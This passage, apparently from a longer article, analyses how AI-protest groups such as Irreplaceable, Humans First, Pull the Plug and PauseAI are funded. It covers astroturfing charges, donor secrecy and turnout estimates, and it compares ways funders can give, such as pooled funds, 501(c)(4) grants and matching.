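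Critics trace the money further back, to Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety more than $10.5 million by early 2024, according to Transformer, which Coefficient Giving also funds. These grants don't show that Moskovitz chose to pay for either campaign, because the center had other donors, including Jaan Tallinn, and nobody has published what, if anything, it spent on Irreplaceable. The center rejected the idea that effective altruists had secretly seeded Humans First, and wrote on X that the less influence the movement had on AI safety, the better.

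Irreplaceable could settle much of this by naming its donors. Protos reported that the group's privacy page mentions an Education Fund and an Action Fund but doesn't name anyone who gives to them. Somebody was funding the group, because it offered organizers $2,000 a week to prepare student walkouts at more than 100 colleges. Each organizer would cover about a dozen main campuses, so eight or nine could have covered 100. Six weeks of their work would cost about $100,000, as much as PauseAI US raised in its late-2024 appeal.

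### Turnout and the charge of astroturfing

The only independent head count from the October 20 walkout seems to be from San Francisco, where about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office. Organizers said the walkout would reach more than 50 locations, about half the number of colleges they had aimed for. Local reports from Boston, Tallahassee and Colorado describe speeches and chants but give no crowd sizes. If every location had matched San Francisco, about 1,200 people would have taken part nationally, but campus events may have been much larger or smaller than a rally outside an office. The number of locations is therefore a better measure of the reach of Irreplaceable's organizers than of the size of its following.

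Irreplaceable also relied on existing groups. The Massachusetts AI Action Network sponsored the Boston event, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). At Florida A&M University, students organized with Dream Defenders, a racial justice group. An organizer from Stop the AI Race spoke in San Francisco, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026).

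These partners brought their own concerns. The students in Florida talked mainly about AI surveillance, according to WTXL's *Florida A&M students join nationwide walkout*. In Boston, the president of the state teachers' union demanded "schools, not screens", Boston 25 News reported in *From classrooms to State House* (2026). The organizer in downtown Denver wanted a statewide moratorium and limits on data centers, according to Denver7's *Artificial Intelligence freeze walkouts hit Denver, Golden, and Fort Collins*. A donor who had paid for a protest about extinction would have found that much of it was about other issues. This is some evidence that the national staff did not script the events. It is also the drift that Anton Leicht warned funders about.

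Labor unions and churches openly pay organizers, so doing so doesn't by itself make a campaign astroturfing. Irreplaceable can be accused of astroturfing because it calls itself "people-powered" and its founders "everyday Americans" but doesn't name its donors. An early Irreplaceable recruiting page also listed preventing superintelligence as one of its aims, so the crowds did not bring that demand to the organization.

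Irreplaceable does not seem to have answered the charge directly. Its closest answer is in *Our Plan*, which argues that people are already angry about data centers, electricity bills, layoffs and AI's effect on children. The group sees its job as turning that anger into political power. Polls and local campaigns show that the anger is real, so this is a reasonable defense of paying organizers, but it doesn't explain why the donors should be secret.

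Humans First shows that people can sincerely join a campaign created by professionals, and that local volunteers can end up answering for an organization they barely know. In July, more than 30 people protested against a planned data center in New Jersey, through wildfire smoke and flooding rain, as part of the group's national day of protest. The group had invited local campaigns to sign themselves up, and the protesters Transformer spoke to knew little about it beyond its name. Renee Spaziani, who helped organize the protest, learned only that day about Kremer's role in January 6, and had already received worried emails from progressives.

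The Dossier, a publication that opposes AI safety groups, argued that the April change proved astroturfing because the members of a real movement would have revolted. The group had launched publicly only in March, so it may not have had many members. The speed of the change suggests that a few people controlled the organization, but it doesn't show that those who joined later were insincere.

Kremer replied that she hadn't known what effective altruism was until a couple of months earlier and that she was not for sale. Even if that is true, the Center for AI Safety could still have shaped the campaign by choosing its first leaders. The center's staff had asked people in AI safety for suggestions, and a former Tea Party organizer recommended her. By August, Humans First had not repaid the center's loan, and Kremer would not disclose its size. She planned to raise more money to repay it, which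 could mean that small donors end up covering the startup costs the center had funded.

Clearer examples of hidden sponsorship come from the AI industry. Build American AI, a nonprofit tied to the super PAC Leading the Future, funded a campaign that offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat, according to Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC*. Lorenz and Johnston, in *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets*, linked the super PAC's network to accounts on both sides of the argument, including a supposed AI skeptic who posted violent rhetoric. A real campaign has more trouble proving it has no connection to such an account if it hides its donors.

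### Pull the Plug's anonymous backer

The claim that Pull the Plug's anonymous backer works in the AI industry comes from an October *Guardian* article. The organizers are the only source for the claim, and the article doesn't include the backer's employer or the amount given. Formosa Deportiva reposted the article, and srednja.hr's *Mladi žele stati na kraju umjetnoj inteligenciji* credits the *Guardian*.

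By then the group had about 300 members and a small staff. Pull The Plug's *About Us* page calls it a grassroots movement set up by "a small group of ordinary people", and lists a fundraiser who seeks money from members, foundations and individuals. The page doesn't mention the anonymous backer.

The money has not visibly softened Pull The Plug's treatment of AI companies. Its members interrupted a dinner where an Nvidia executive was due to speak, and one of them stood on a chair to address a conference with speakers from OpenAI and Amazon. The group has not narrowed its message to extinction either. Its *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, for a march in London on December 5, concentrates on copyright, misinformation, surveillance and the environment. The backer may simply agree with the group. But if the backer works for an AI company, supporters cannot check whether the group's choice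 of targets favors that company.

The backer might lose their job if named, which is a good reason for anonymity. The group could still publish the amount, the share of its budget the gift covers, any conditions, and the type of employer the backer has. Its supporters could then judge the backer's influence without knowing the name.

Pull the Plug's tactics add to the risk of being named as a donor. Some of its activists came from Just Stop Oil and Extinction Rebellion, and it endorses direct action that other AI campaigns reject. In August, an activist who had blocked the entrance to OpenAI's headquarters went to jail. The *Guardian* believed this was the first time an anti-AI protester had been jailed for direct action. Fournes called tactics such as gluing oneself to roads "extremely counterproductive" and a gift to the AI companies. Reporters will probably ask a disruptive group's donors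 about any further arrests.

The Climate Emergency Fund pools its donors' money so that no donor has to pay an activist directly, but its donors have still been publicly linked to disruptive protests. After the fund accidentally released a list of its foreign grants, *Fund Backed by Hollywood Stars Like Jane Fonda, Barbra Streisand* (Catenacci, 2026) tied its celebrity backers to protesters who throw soup at paintings. The list showed $964,200 for 19 groups in 2025, an average of about $51,000 each. The fund did not have to disclose these small grants, but keeping them private helped the conservative *Washington Free Beacon* present them as a secret.

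### Ways to give

Funders can reduce some of these risks by changing how they give.

| Way of giving | Risk it reduces | Risk it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund | One donor controls the campaign | The fund's staff may control it instead, and critics can still name the donors |
| 501(c)(4) grant | The campaign avoids lobbying and candidates to protect its charitable status | Fewer donors can give, so each has more influence, and their names may stay secret |
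| Matching small donations | The campaign has money but few real supporters | It raises too little if few people give |
| Multi-year support | The campaign changes its demands to win next year's grant | It loses most of its income when the grant ends |
| Public disclosure | Critics expose a hidden donor | Critics attack the named donor, who may still influence the campaign privately |

A pooled fund protects a campaign best when any one donor could leave without forcing the campaign to close. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendation for PauseAI Global drew on two donors, but about two thirds of the money was Tallinn's. If he stopped giving, he would leave a large gap in the campaign's funding, whatever the evaluators thought of the campaign. More donors would help, provided the fund's staff don't all have the same idea of what a respectable protest looks like.

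A 501(c)(4) grant makes most sense for a group that plans to press legislators and candidates. Humans in Control wants its volunteers to question presidential candidates in the early primary states, which its charitable arm cannot pay for. Without 501(c)(4) money, the group would have a reason to give more library talks and ask fewer candidates for promises. The law would then channel the movement even if no donor wanted it to. But American law generally doesn't require a 501(c)(4) to name its donors, so a funder worried about astroturfing should publish the grant.

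Matching ties a large gift to evidence of wider support, but it can leave a young group with very little money. PauseAI US's 2024 appeal raised $90,000 from one donor and $10,000 from everyone else. If the large donor had offered only to match the other gifts dollar for dollar, and the others had given no more, the group would have received $20,000, enough to run for about three and a half weeks. To reach the same $100,000, the other donors would have had to give $50,000, five times as much as they did. A safer grant would guarantee enough money to pay the core staff and offer a match on top. The match should also be real, since small donors' gifts bring in no extra money if the large donor plans to give the full amount anyway.

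Multi-year support suits organizing because the work is slow. Irreplaceable's plan runs from building a base in 2026 to binding federal rules by January 1, 2030, with the 2028 presidential election in between. An organizer on a one-year grant would be looking for new money well before that election. A long grant also gives the funder less control, because the group can disagree without losing its next payment, and it makes a funding mistake harder to undo.

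Long grants also need a plan for when they end. The money recommended for PauseAI Global would last only 18 months at the $1 million budget it hoped for. If it hired quickly, it could have a larger staff in 2028 and still need to satisfy the same two donors. A funder could pay $750,000 in the first year, $500,000 in the second and $250,000 in the third, so the group has to replace the money gradually. If members don't make up the difference, the group would shrink in stages instead of closing suddenly.

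Disclosure works best before anyone asks for it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its recommendations, so critics can't claim to have uncovered them. Humans First admitted to a loan but not its size, which left critics to guess. A full disclosure would also cover any conditions and whether the funder helped choose the movement's leaders or central demand, because even a fairly small grant can bring the kind of influence Francis describes.

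None of these arrangements shows whether a campaign could survive without its main funder. Humans in Control has a good measure of this, which is whether volunteers stay, take on real responsibility and build teams that keep going without close direction from staff. The group was too new in 2026 to report a result. A funder could ask for those figures after a year, before deciding whether to renew a grant. But if renewal depended on them, the campaign would have a reason to recruit whoever made them look good.
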